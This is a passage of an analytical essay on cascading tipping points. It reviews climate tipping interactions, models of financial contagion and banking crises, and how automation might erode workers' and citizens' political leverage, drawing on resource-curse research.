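The review changed some of the experts' judgments. The link from Greenland to West Antarctica works through sea level, because higher seas can lift coastal ice off the bedrock. Kriegler and colleagues noted that a study published after the survey suggested the ice was more stable than the experts had thought, and the link fell from among the strongest to moderate. El Niño's effect on the Amazon went from uncertain to strongly destabilizing. *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades* concludes that researchers cannot rule out cascades over centuries to millennia at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming, or sooner above 2 °C. This claim is much weaker than the 61% figure, and the evidence supports it better.

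The review gives its ratings in words, so later models still relied on the survey for numbers. Bara and colleagues converted the ratings using links on which the survey and the review agreed. The review rates Greenland's effect on the Atlantic as strong, and the survey gave it a maximum factor of 10, so they assigned a maximum weight of 10 to every link rated strong. These included El Niño's effect on coral reefs, which the survey did not cover. They acknowledge that this conversion may have introduced errors. They also note that the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* assesses more links than the review but doesn't give their strengths.

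These studies agree that links are mostly destabilizing, but they are not independent of one another. Wunderling is an author of the 2021 study, the 2024 review and the 2026 model, and all three draw on answers that a few dozen people gave in 2005 and 2006. In 2021, Wunderling and colleagues called for a new survey with more elements and links.

### When West Antarctic melt protects the Atlantic circulation

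It is unclear whether melting in West Antarctica would strengthen or weaken the Atlantic circulation, because meltwater in the Southern Ocean has opposing effects. It reduces the sinking of water around Antarctica, which tends to strengthen sinking in the north, and it cools the region, which strengthens the southern winds that help drive the circulation. But some of the fresh water drifts into the North Atlantic, where it hinders sinking as Greenland's meltwater does.

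In *West Antarctic Meltwater can Prevent an AMOC Collapse*, Sinet, von der Heydt and Dijkstra (2025) used CLIMBER-X, a climate model of intermediate detail, to test the combined effect of meltwater from Greenland and West Antarctica on the Atlantic circulation (AMOC). In their baseline run, Greenland's ice melted over 3,500 years and the circulation collapsed after about 1,100 years. They then repeated the run with meltwater from West Antarctica added, varying when it started and how long it lasted.

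In one run, West Antarctica began to melt 200 years after Greenland did and finished within 700 years, and the circulation did not collapse. At first, the Antarctic meltwater weakened it faster than Greenland's alone had. This also slowed the circular surface currents that normally carry Greenland's meltwater south, so fresh water piled up near Greenland and stopped water from sinking there. Less fresh water reached the region south of 55° N. Once the Antarctic pulse faded, the water in that region grew saltier and denser and kept sinking, so the circulation survived in a weaker form.

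With other timings, West Antarctic melting sometimes brought the collapse forward and sometimes only delayed it. If the melting began after the circulation had collapsed, it could speed up or slow down the recovery. Preventing a collapse required a fast, strong pulse of meltwater that peaked about 1,000 years before Greenland's. Sinet and colleagues argue that such a pulse is plausible under high emissions, which could tip both ice sheets within a century of each other. But no tested pattern of West Antarctic melting prevented a collapse when Greenland melted in 1,000 years instead of 3,500. The *Science Advances* version of the study has a more cautious title, *Meltwater from West Antarctic Ice Sheet Tipping Affects AMOC Resilience*.

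Bara and colleagues reply that the Atlantic overturning circulation is also linked to other subsystems. When they included all the links, interactions increased the circulation's average risk of tipping by the year 2350 in every scenario, despite any protection from West Antarctica.

This reply does not refute the finding, because the two models cover mostly different scenarios. In the 2026 model, West Antarctica has only about a 4% chance of collapsing by 2100, even with the highest emissions. At that probability, the strongest protective link the model allows would lower the Atlantic circulation's yearly chance of collapse by only about a tenth. Sinet and colleagues ask what would happen if the ice sheet collapsed quickly. Their result also poses a problem for both network models, which treat each link as either stabilizing or destabilizing for a whole run. In CLIMBER-X, the same link can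 be either, depending on how fast the ice melts and when.

In their experiments, Sinet and colleagues set the melting of both ice sheets in advance, so a weaker Atlantic circulation could not cool Greenland or warm the seas around West Antarctica. They tested how the ice sheets affect the circulation, but not whether feedback between the circulation and the ice sheets would produce a cascade.

### What detailed climate models can check

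Detailed climate models calculate the movement of air and water from physical laws, so researchers can use them to test a link between subsystems without relying on anyone's opinion. The usual method is to add fresh water to the simulated ocean at a chosen rate and see how the circulation responds.

Climate studies support the idea that Greenland's melting destabilizes the Atlantic circulation, but they raise doubts about how strong the effect is. *Fate of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2016) combined results from eight models and projected that the circulation would weaken by 18% by the 2090s with moderate emissions and by 37% with high ones. Greenland's meltwater was a secondary cause. Live Science's *Greenland meltwater will drive a 'strong weakening, but not a shutdown'* describes a newer study in which meltwater could add a further 40% weakening by 2300 without stopping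 the circulation. Most of that effect came after 2100, and most climate models leave this meltwater out.

Neither result rules out a factor of 10, since both cover only the first few centuries of melting. The speed of melting is a stronger reason to doubt it. In CLIMBER-X, Greenland's meltwater alone made the circulation collapse only if the ice melted within about 3,900 years. Yet in the 2026 model, Greenland typically takes 10,000 years to collapse, and its loss still multiplies the Atlantic's yearly risk by up to 11. Sinet and colleagues varied only the meltwater, and warming also weakens the circulation directly, so slower melting might be enough in a hotter world. But the link may be weak if the ice takes 10,000 years to melt, even if it is strong when melting takes 2,000.

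Greenland's effect on the Atlantic also probably contributes little to the risk of Atlantic collapse that Bara and colleagues calculate for the next few centuries. In their model, the Greenland ice sheet has less than a 3.5% chance of collapsing by 2350, and its collapse would raise the Atlantic's yearly chance of collapse by at most about a third. In the hottest scenario, more of the added risk must come from Arctic sea ice and permafrost, which collapse much sooner. The survey's five events included neither, and the 2024 review could not rate how strongly permafrost affects the Atlantic.

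Researchers cannot yet use detailed models to check a whole cascade. According to Wunderling and colleagues, these models still represent some tipping elements poorly, and running them for thousands of years with many different settings would take too much computing power. Bara and colleagues could solve their simpler model for 500 sets of links and about 10,000 temperatures in 15 minutes on a personal computer. They see their model and the detailed ones as complementary and want to compare their results with those of the Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project, an international effort to run the same tipping experiments in many detailed models. That project could not easily measure a probability factor, however, because a single run shows whether a collapse happened but not how likely it was.

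Researchers may also have missed some links. *Uneven attention to climate tipping points* counted 20,736 research records on 14 tipping elements from 2000 to 2025 and found them concentrated on Greenland and the Atlantic circulation. Abrupt permafrost thaw received little attention despite its fairly low estimated threshold. Bara and colleagues warn that one missing link could change a subsystem's estimated risk considerably, since some known links change it by up to 30 percentage points.

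Researchers who study society cannot run even this partial check, because no simulation of a political system is based on anything as well established as the physics of moving water. They would have to estimate a probability factor for the economy's effect on politics from expert judgment and historical comparisons. The climate studies show how much the results could then depend on the wording of a question or the form of an equation.

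## How failures spread through financial networks

Climate researchers had to ask experts how strongly one subsystem affects another. In banking, loan contracts record much of this information. If one bank has lent another 100 million dollars, the lender can lose at most that amount on the loan. Economists can therefore calculate how far a failure would spread and compare the results with real crises.

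### Capital and clearing payments

A bank's assets are mostly loans to households, firms and other banks. Its debts are its customers' deposits and the money it has borrowed. The difference between its assets and its debts is its capital, which belongs to the owners.

Suppose a bank has assets of 210 and debts of 200, so its capital is 10. If its borrowers fail to repay 8, the owners lose 8 and the bank can still pay everyone in full. If they fail to repay 30, the bank is 20 short, so it defaults and its creditors lose 20. Capital acts as a buffer, so creditors lose only the part of a loss that exceeds it. If one of those creditors is a bank, its loss may exceed its own capital, and then it defaults too. Because losses pass from borrower to lender, the borrower is upstream and the lender downstream.

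When banks owe one another money in a circle, what each can pay depends on what the others pay. Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published a solution in 2001, based on three principles that *Rethinking Financial Contagion* (2016) lists. A bank never pays out more than it has, its owners get nothing until its creditors have their money, and creditors share any shortfall in proportion to their claims. Each bank's total payment is therefore:

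payment = the smaller of (its debts) and (its outside assets + what other banks pay it)

A set of payments that satisfies this rule for every bank at once is called a set of *clearing payments*. Glasserman and Young (2016), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, explain that there is exactly one such set if every bank owes money to someone outside the network, either directly or through a chain of other banks.

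Suppose banks A, B and C have each lent 110 to households. A owes B 100, B owes C 100, C owes A 100, and each bank also owes its depositors 100. Each has assets of 210, debts of 200 and capital of 10. Then A's household loans turn out to be worth only 5.

If C pays in full, A has 105 to cover debts of 200, so it pays 52.5 to B and 52.5 to its depositors. B then has 162.5 and pays C 81.25. C has 191.25 and pays A about 95.6, which is less than the 100 we assumed, so A can pay less too. Repeating the calculation lowers the payments by smaller and smaller amounts until they settle:

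| Bank | Outside assets | Receives from another bank | Pays to another bank | Pays to depositors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 95 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 110 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 110 | 80 | 95 | 95 |

All three banks default, although only A made bad loans. The owners lose 30 and the depositors 75, which add up to A's original loss of 105. The links between the banks determine who bears the loss but do not add to it. If B had started with capital of 50, it would have absorbed its loss of 47.5 from A, and C would have lost nothing.

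Bankruptcy costs add to the loss. If each failed bank in the example also lost a tenth of its assets to legal fees and delays, the depositors would lose about 116 instead of 75. Glasserman and Young cite a study of American bank failures from 1986 to 2007, in which legal and administrative costs for the 25 largest banks ranged from 0.3% to 13% of assets, with a median of 5.7%.

According to *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks* (2025), central banks now use models inspired by Eisenberg and Noe in their stress tests, which check whether banks would survive an imagined crisis.

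### Why contagion needs a middling number of links

Calculating clearing payments requires a full list of debts. In 2002, the network scientist Duncan Watts proposed a simpler model that shows which kinds of network are prone to cascades. In this model, an element switches when the share of its neighbors that have switched reaches its threshold. *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains that Watts called an element *vulnerable* if a single switched neighbor is enough to switch it. For an element with k neighbors, this means a threshold of at most 1/k. *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* notes that elements never switch back. The model assumes this permanence, whereas in the cusp equation hysteresis results from feedback.

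In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) applied this idea to banks. In their model, each bank spreads its interbank loans, A, evenly over j borrowers, and a borrower that defaults repays nothing. One default costs the bank A/j, and the bank fails if this exceeds its capital, K. In their main example, A is 20% of the bank's assets and K is 4%. A bank with four borrowers loses 5% of its assets when one defaults, so it fails. A bank with five borrowers loses 4%, which its capital just covers. Banks with fewer than five borrowers are therefore vulnerable.

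Let z be the average number of banks that lend to each bank. It is also the average number of borrowers per bank, since every loan has one lender and one borrower. Early in a cascade, the average number of further failures that each failure causes is:

R = z × (share of lenders that are vulnerable)

If R is below 1, the failures die out. If it is above 1, they can keep multiplying, like a feedback with a loop gain above 1. A higher z gives each failed bank more lenders to harm, but it also makes those lenders less vulnerable, because they have spread their loans more widely. In a network where every possible loan is equally likely, a lender is vulnerable if it has at most three borrowers besides the failed one. That gives these values:

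| Average number of borrowers (z) | Vulnerable lenders | Further failures per failure (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 86% | 1.71 |
| 3 | 65% | 1.94 |
| 4 | 43% | 1.73 |
| 5 | 27% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 15% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.34 |

Contagion can spread widely only if z is between about 1.0 and 5.8. Below that range, a failed bank has too few lenders to keep the cascade going, and above it, nearly all of the failed bank's lenders survive.

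These limits apply to an extremely large network, where early failures rarely share a lender. The range was somewhat wider in Gai and Kapadia's simulations, which used 1,000 banks. For each value of z, they drew 1,000 random networks, wiped out one bank's outside assets and counted the result as contagion if more than 5% of the banks failed. Contagion was most common when z was between 3 and 4, occurring in about 80% of runs. For each value of z above 8, it occurred in at most 5 of the 1,000 runs, but every bank failed each time.

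Contagion can be rare yet spread through the whole network, because the links that protect a bank from one default also expose it to several. For example, a bank with eight borrowers loses 2.5% of its assets and survives if one defaults, but loses 5% and fails if two do. A cascade in a well-connected network therefore usually stops at once. But if it starts among a cluster of vulnerable banks, it can grow until the safer banks have two or three failed borrowers each and fail too.

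A recession can make such a network much more dangerous by reducing every bank's capital. If capital falls from 4% to 3% of assets, banks with up to six borrowers become vulnerable, and the upper limit of the dangerous range for z rises from about 5.8 to 9.1. A network with eight borrowers per bank, which was almost immune before, is now well within that range. Gai and Kapadia therefore warn against treating survival of past shocks as evidence of safety. In the 2010 version of their paper, they apply the warning to the years before 2007, when the financial system withstood some fairly large shocks.

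The upper limit depends on banks dividing a fixed amount of lending among their borrowers. If banks with more borrowers also lend more in total, extra links protect them less. If their total lending grows faster than the number of borrowers, extra links always increase the risk.

### Small shocks and large ones

Gai and Kapadia varied the number of links. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, also varied the size of the shock. In their model, each bank earns a and must pay v to outside creditors, such as depositors, before it repays other banks. It normally has a − v to spare. With n banks, the critical size of a shock to one of them is:

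critical shock = n × (a − v)

If debts between banks are large enough, a shock smaller than the total spare money in the system does the least damage when every bank lends equally to all the others. A shock larger than that makes all the banks in such a network fail.

For example, suppose there are ten banks with 2 to spare each, so the critical shock is 20. If one bank loses 15, it absorbs 2 and passes on the other 13. If the other nine share this equally, each loses about 1.4 and survives. In a ring, where each bank has only one lender, the whole 13 falls on the next bank, which passes on 11, and so on. Six more banks fail before the remaining loss is small enough for the next one to absorb.

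If the first bank loses 25 instead, the spare 20 runs out and all ten banks fail in both networks. Dividing the banks into two separate groups of five limits the damage:

| Pattern of loans | Failures after a shock of 15 | Failures after a shock of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends to all the others | 1 | 10 |
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked within each | 5 | 5 |

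The divided network does worse after the small shock because only five banks can share the loss. After the large shock, it protects the other five banks by leaving more of the loss with the first bank's outside creditors, who lose 15 instead of 5. Those five banks can then keep their long-term projects, which they would have to abandon if they failed.

If several banks suffer equal shocks, the critical size of each shock is the system's spare money divided by the number of banks hit. Two shocks of 12 would therefore overwhelm the ten banks, which could absorb either one alone. Many moderate losses at once can turn helpful links between banks into harmful ones, just as one very large loss can.

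### More partners or deeper dependence

An organization in a financial network can become more connected by having more partners or by depending more on the ones it has. *Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2014) calls the number of partners *diversification* and the degree of dependence *integration*. An organization can increase diversification by dividing the same holdings among more partners, and integration by keeping the same partners and holding more of each.

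In one model of financial contagion, organizations own shares in one another, and if an organization's value falls below a threshold, it fails and loses further value. Suppose two firms own half of each other. After accounting for these holdings, each firm's value is two-thirds of its own asset plus one-third of the other's. A firm fails if its value drops below 50, and each failure destroys another 50, a loss the two firms share in the same proportions. If their assets are worth 40 and 65, the first firm is worth 48.3 and fails. The second would be worth 56.7, but its third of the loss reduces its value to 40, so it fails too.

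A 2012 version of "Financial Networks and Contagion", by Elliott, Golub and Jackson, includes simulations of 100 organizations. Half of each organization was owned by others in the network, and it failed if it lost more than 7% of its value. When organizations had an average of three partners or fewer, the loss of one organization's asset caused less than 20% of them to fail. Large cascades were common when the average was between about 5 and 15 partners. Above that, cascades shrank because each organization owned only a small share of any other.

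Raising integration from 10% to 50% increased the number of failures. At much higher levels, the first failure became less likely, because an organization that mostly owns parts of others depends less on its own asset. A large cascade requires an initial failure, partners that depend heavily on the failed organization, and enough links to spread the damage. Diversification and integration each make some of these conditions more likely and others less likely.

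Elliott and colleagues also simulated a network closer to real banking, with ten large organizations linked to one another and 90 small ones that each had one large partner. The failure of a large organization affected only its small partners until the large ones owned about 29% of one another. Above that level, failures began to spread among the large organizations and from them to the rest. A regulator who looked only at the average number of links in such a network would miss this risk.

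### Are default chains common?

Researchers have used data on actual or estimated loans between banks to simulate the failure of individual banks. Gai and Kapadia report that these studies found fairly little scope for contagion in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands.

Glasserman and Young explain why default chains tend to be short. In their example, a mortgage company has assets of 100 and capital of 5, and owes 95 to an investment bank whose capital is also 5. A loss of 5 uses up the company's capital, and a loss of 10 uses up the bank's as well. Large losses are much less likely than small ones. Under their assumptions about how losses are distributed, if the company has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that its losses also cause the bank to fail is less than 1 in 10,000. A third bank in the chain fails only if the company loses 13, which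 has a chance of less than about 1 in 160,000. In this chain, an institution is therefore much less likely to fail because of another's losses than because of its own.

They also calculated how much links can add to expected losses across the whole system. If all banks have the same outside assets and the same chance δ of failing directly, then:

increase in expected losses ≤ δ / (1 − β)

Here β is the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other banks. Glasserman and Young estimated this share for 90 large European banks and found a median of about 12% and a maximum of 43%. If each bank had a 1% chance of failing directly, links between banks would therefore raise expected losses by at most about 1.8%.

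Bankruptcy costs can raise this limit. If bankruptcy destroys another γ dollars for every dollar by which a failed bank's debts exceed its assets, (1 + γ) × β replaces β in the formula. With γ = 1, the limit rises from 1.8% to about 7%. If (1 + γ) × β exceeds 1, the formula no longer gives a limit, and losses within the banking system can escalate.

A low expected loss does not rule out the rare, total collapses that Gai and Kapadia found, because very unlikely events add little to an average. Acemoglu and colleagues also object that Glasserman and Young's model limits how large a shock can be, since it has no outside creditors with priority over other banks.

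Real banks also differ greatly in size. *How likely is contagion in financial networks?* (Young and Glasserman, 2014) found that links matter most when bank sizes vary and the first bank to fail has little capital relative to its assets and owes a large share of its debts to other banks. *Solvency distress contagion risk* (Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson, 2021) concluded that real interbank networks, which have few links and an uneven structure, are particularly prone to spreading financial distress. Chains of defaults alone are usually small, but they can still do harm.

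### Fire sales, runs and shared holdings

Loans to other financial institutions make up only a small part of most balance sheets, so losses on them can explain only part of a crisis. *Liquidity risk and contagion*, a 2005 Bank of England paper, argued that falling asset prices could make systemic risk larger than people thought.

In a *fire sale*, banks that need cash sell assets quickly, which lowers the price of similar assets at other banks. Gai and Kapadia added this to their simulations by having failed banks sell all their outside assets. The price fell by 10% once a tenth of the system's assets had been sold. Outside assets were 80% of each bank's total and capital was 4%, so a 5% fall in price would wipe out a bank's capital. Under these assumptions, the price falls that far when about one bank in twenty has failed and sold its assets, and the remaining banks would then fail even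 if they had never lent to the others.

A *run* begins when creditors withdraw their money. Glasserman and Young show that the arithmetic of a run resembles that of a default cascade with each link reversed. A bank that loses funding calls in its loans to other banks, which then lose funding themselves. In one of their examples, a bank loses 50 in funding and has 10 in cash, so it needs to call in loans worth 40. If it fears worse to come, it may call in up to 200. This kind of hoarding can make a run larger at each step, unlike a default chain, where capital absorbs part of the loss at each step.

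The financial crisis of 2008 involved several of these channels at once. The insurer AIG had guaranteed banks against losses on pools of assets, including risky mortgages. In many cases, losses never grew large enough for AIG to have to pay, but as payment became more likely, the banks demanded collateral that AIG could not provide. The government provided the money. The official inquiry into the crisis concluded that without this rescue, AIG's collapse could have brought down other institutions. This may be the closest the crisis came to a large default cascade, but nobody can know how far defaults would have spread.

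When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the most important direct loss fell on the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that held Lehman's debt. Investors then withdrew money from other money-market funds, including some that had lent nothing to Lehman. The Treasury stopped the run within a week by guaranteeing the funds' assets. Glasserman and Young describe these events as more like a run than a cascade of defaults. They consider loss of confidence one of the most important ways that links between institutions increase risk.

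Financial institutions can also fail together with almost no links between them. Hundreds of American savings and loan associations failed in the 1980s, at an estimated cost of 160 billion dollars. They had lent very little to one another, but rising interest rates hurt them all, and many had invested in the same regional property market. In August 2007, investment funds that traded by similar formulas lost money together after some of them had to sell shares quickly. The funds had no contracts with one another but held many of the same shares.

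The American bank failures of March 2023 combined a shared driver, rising interest rates, with runs by depositors. Higher rates had reduced the value of Silicon Valley Bank's long-term bonds, and customers withdrew about 42 billion dollars in a single day. Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, after a run by its own depositors. The failure spread through fear among customers whose deposits exceeded the insurance limit, not through an unpaid loan between the two banks. The government responded by guaranteeing all deposits at both banks.

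### What carries over to society

Buffers absorb losses in society much as they do in banking. A strike fund lets workers keep bargaining without wages for a while, and public trust may help a court survive a government's refusal to obey a ruling. A buffer that can absorb one loss may be too small for a second that comes before it has recovered. A shared driver can also reduce several buffers at once, as a recession reduces banks' capital. In the cusp model, a buffer corresponds to the distance between the outside pressure and the effective threshold.

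The size of the shock could determine whether links within the economy help or harm. Unemployment insurance spreads the cost of one industry's decline across all the others. If 5% of workers lose their jobs, taxes on the other 95% can support them, but if half do, the same system puts a heavy burden on those still employed and may run out of money. Societies' success in absorbing the decline of farming or coal mining is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI replaced workers in most industries at once.

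Unlike a banking shock, which destroys wealth, automation could increase it. Society might have more than enough to support everyone, but the new wealth could belong to a small group that is hard to tax. The banking models assume that spare money in the system goes toward paying debts, but no such rule applies to the profits of automated firms.

Elliott and colleagues' distinction also applies to tax revenue. A government that taxes wages in twenty industries may still depend almost entirely on employment for its revenue. Taxing wages in ten more industries would not help much if AI affected them all. Taxing profits or land as well would reduce that dependence.

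The crises of 2008 and 2023 suggest that looking for a single direct link between domains could be misleading. Job losses, surveillance and loss of trust might each be manageable alone but overwhelm political institutions together. Officials might also stop resisting a ruler because they expect others to give in, just as depositors withdraw money because they expect others to. A study that finds that lower tax revenue alone does little harm to democracy could therefore be wrong to conclude that the economy poses little danger to politics.

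### Where the comparison with banks fails

Gai and Kapadia's limits on the number of links depend on having many similar banks. When z is 3, a failed bank harms three lenders on average, and it makes sense to ask what share of them is vulnerable. Society has only three very different domains in this account, so the upper limit, above which links protect more than they harm, has no clear meaning for them. It could apply within a domain that has many similar parts, such as local newspapers or regional governments.

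Exposures in society are also much harder to measure than those in finance. Regulators had incomplete information about AIG's obligations in 2008, but they could have examined its contracts. There is no similar record of how much a parliament's independence depends on workers' ability to strike.

The law defines default and determines who gets paid afterwards, and Eisenberg and Noe's calculation depends on those rules. No equivalent rules define when a political institution has failed or how the loss of influence is divided. Researchers would usually agree about whether a bank had missed a payment, but two of them could study the same country and disagree about whether its democracy had tipped.

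Banks can also receive help from outside their network. The American government ended the run on money-market funds in 2008 with a guarantee that investors believed. In a cascade from the economy to politics, the government would be part of the system at risk. Help could still come from courts, voters or other countries, but it would be safer to protect their ability to act before the cascade begins.

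## From labor's economic leverage to political power

Citizens have influence over a government that depends on their work. Workers can strike, and the taxes on their wages fund the state. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Unions use members' dues to support candidates and ask members to vote. Automation could weaken all of these sources of influence, some gradually and others suddenly.

### Why elites share power

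Most Western societies extended voting rights during the nineteenth century, and large programs of redistribution followed. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. They could have offered money instead, but a payment this year does not guarantee another next year, when the danger may have passed. The vote lets citizens decide on future payments themselves, so it works as a commitment.

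Suppose elites can pay citizens up to 10 units a year, and a revolution would leave citizens 4 units a year better off. Citizens can organize a serious revolt in only one year out of ten, and elites have no reason to pay in the other nine. Even if elites pay the full 10 in every year when citizens could revolt, citizens receive an average of 1 a year, so they do better by revolting. If citizens had the vote and used it to obtain 5 a year, they would have no reason to revolt.

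Now suppose automated policing makes a revolution less likely to succeed, so citizens expect to gain less from it. Elites still have to offer the vote if the expected gain falls from 4 to 3 or 2. Once it falls below 1, occasional payments are enough to prevent a revolution. In this example, a gradual loss of leverage suddenly changes what elites need to concede.

Taking the vote away is a different decision from granting it. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) point out that democracy redistributes more than other regimes, which gives the rich a reason to stage a coup, especially in very unequal societies. In a later book, they add that elites create democracy only when repression is costly enough. Automation could strengthen the motive for a coup by concentrating income, and could also make repression cheaper. But the vote would never have worked as a commitment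 if elites could cancel it as soon as the threat passed. The theory therefore implies that people need more leverage to win the vote than to keep it, a form of hysteresis that could let democracy outlast some of the leverage that created it.

There is some historical evidence for the theory. For *Who Revolts?* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig collected data on the social makeup of opposition movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were more likely to result in democracy, and this finding held up when the researchers tested other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo, peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform, perhaps because peasants lacked the power to change the regime or had little desire for democracy.

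Yet rulers also needed peasants, who grew the food and filled the armies, so being needed was apparently not enough to gain political power. People must also be able to withdraw their work together, which is easier in a factory than across hundreds of villages.

### Strikes

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect unions to lose leverage as employers gain AI alternatives to workers. How suddenly this happens depends on how much of the work can continue during a strike.

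Suppose a pay rise would cost a company 10 million dollars, a full stoppage would cost it 1 million a day, and the workers can hold out for 20 days. A strike would cost the company 20 million, so it has good reason to give in. If AI can keep 40% of production going, the strike costs 12 million and the workers can still win. Their threat stops working at 50%, when the strike costs no more than the pay rise. At 60%, the strike costs only 8 million and the company can wait.

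Other companies would reach this point at different levels of automation, so workers' power could decline gradually across the country even though each workforce lost its power suddenly. The decline would be faster if a single AI system learned to do the same job everywhere at once.

Partial automation can also give the remaining workers more leverage. If AI runs nine of the ten stages of a production line, the people at the tenth can still stop the whole line. They keep this power until AI can do their stage too. But only a few technicians would have it, and they might use it to raise their own pay rather than to defend everyone's political rights.

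### Taxes on wages

A *rentier state* gets much of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Rentier-state theory holds that such a government has less need to listen to its people. It can keep taxes low, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends money, and it can pay powerful groups such as the army to stay loyal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxes on AI profits could have a similar effect.

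Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, center their argument on this comparison. They think governments and companies build schools and pay good salaries largely because productive people bring in revenue. If AI brought in the revenue instead, this reason would disappear. They answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by saying that the demand might remain, but the state would have less reason to fund the schools.

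A warning sign that the change has begun, the essay also proposes, would be a rich democracy whose revenue started to look like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia. *The Intelligence Curse* puts oil's share of state revenue at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

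This channel should weaken gradually, roughly in proportion to the share of revenue that depends on people's work. A tax revolt that stops a quarter of these payments costs the government 20% of its revenue if that share is 80%, but 5% if it is 20%. Some effects could take much longer to appear. Kulveit and colleagues note that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments began investing in education. If a government stopped investing in its people, the political damage might take just as long to appear.

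The comparison with oil is imperfect because a ruler can own an oil field but might have to tax AI companies. Those companies could threaten to move abroad or to stop providing services the state relies on. The government would then depend on a few firms instead of its citizens. Ordinary people would lose influence either way, but protecting them would require limiting the power of companies as well as the government.

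### Soldiers and officials

Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this restrains governments. A government cannot do too much harm to the groups its soldiers and police come from, because the security forces could overthrow it or let others do so. Individual officers can also refuse an order.

This restraint could fail at a threshold. Suppose a ruler employs 100,000 police and soldiers and needs 60,000 of them to put down a nationwide protest. If half would refuse, only 50,000 remain and the ruler has to negotiate. If drones and automated surveillance cut the number needed to 45,000, the ruler can suppress the protest even though just as many would refuse.

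Security forces employ only a small part of the population, so this leverage could disappear while most people still had jobs. Protecting civilian jobs would not preserve it. Countries could protect it more directly by requiring that people who are free to refuse approve any use of force.

### What oil wealth did to politics

Oil offers the closest historical test of what happens when governments need their citizens less. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) had disputed this. It compared changes in resource income with changes in democracy in 53 countries that relied on natural resources. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to fall in only eight of them and to rise in 19, with no clear pattern in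 the other 26. Statistical tests on a larger group of countries, with data from 1800 to 2006, also found no sign that oil harmed democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They objected that a country can become more democratic and still be held back by oil, if similar countries without oil democratize faster. They also argued that most of the two centuries were irrelevant, because no country produced even 100 dollars' worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry or renegotiated their contracts. One study they cite estimates that nationalization raised the state's share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

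From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least 500 dollars of oil income per person as producers, the difference was fivefold.

The timing supports the rentier argument, because oil seems to have mattered only once the money reached the government. It also suggests that AI profits would not make a government independent of its citizens unless the government could collect those profits. But the size of the effect is uncertain. An extra 2,618 dollars of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about one point out of 100 if the turning point is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low, because their model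 combines autocracies with democracies, and other studies find no average effect in democracies.

They also suggest that oil-rich autocracies passed a "critical threshold" of financial power in the 1970s, though they say they cannot prove it. A sudden change in politics is weak evidence for a threshold here, because oil revenue also changed suddenly. Showing a threshold would require finding a small increase in revenue that had a much larger effect than earlier increases of the same size.

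Pinckney (2020), in *Curving the Resource Curse*, examined how the effect varies with the amount of oil. The study covers autocracies from 1945 to 2013 and 142 years in which a major nonviolent campaign began in one of them. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and sought to change the regime, win independence or end an occupation. The formula for the effect of oil includes both the logarithm of oil and gas revenue per person and its square, so the effect can change direction as revenue rises. With Pinckney's control variables held constant, the results imply these odds of a new campaign:

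| Yearly oil and gas revenue per person | Odds of a new campaign, compared with no oil |
|---|---|
| 7 dollars | 1.3 times |
| 70 dollars | The same |
| 450 dollars | Half |
| 1,000 dollars | A third |
| 8,000 dollars | About a thirteenth |

The rise at low levels is less certain than the fall at high ones. Pinckney suggests that a little oil may help the economy grow, which could encourage protest, before its harmful effects become strong enough to matter. The smooth decline does not rule out a threshold, because this formula can only produce a smooth curve.

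Nonviolent campaigns usually need mass participation, divisions within the elite and defections from the security forces. Rulers can use oil money to buy off the public, the elite and the security forces. Pinckney cites studies finding that campaigns in states with more resource revenue are more likely to fail and more likely to break up after repression. AI could go further by automating the work of some of the security forces, leaving rulers with fewer people whose loyalty they need to buy.

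### Oil and existing democracies

These studies provide something close to the probability factor that climate researchers had to ask experts for. Since 1980, non-democracies with significant oil income have been less than half as likely as usual to become democracies, a factor below 0.5. Those who fear AI's effect on democracy need a different factor, the one by which a loss of leverage multiplies the chance that an existing democracy collapses. If oil has no effect on democracies on average, its factor is about 1.

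In *Resource windfalls, political regimes*, Caselli models why windfalls affect democracies and autocracies differently. In the model, those in power choose how open to make political competition, and potential challengers decide whether to try to unseat them. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic escaped the harm. This suggests weak democracies are more at risk than the average effect implies.

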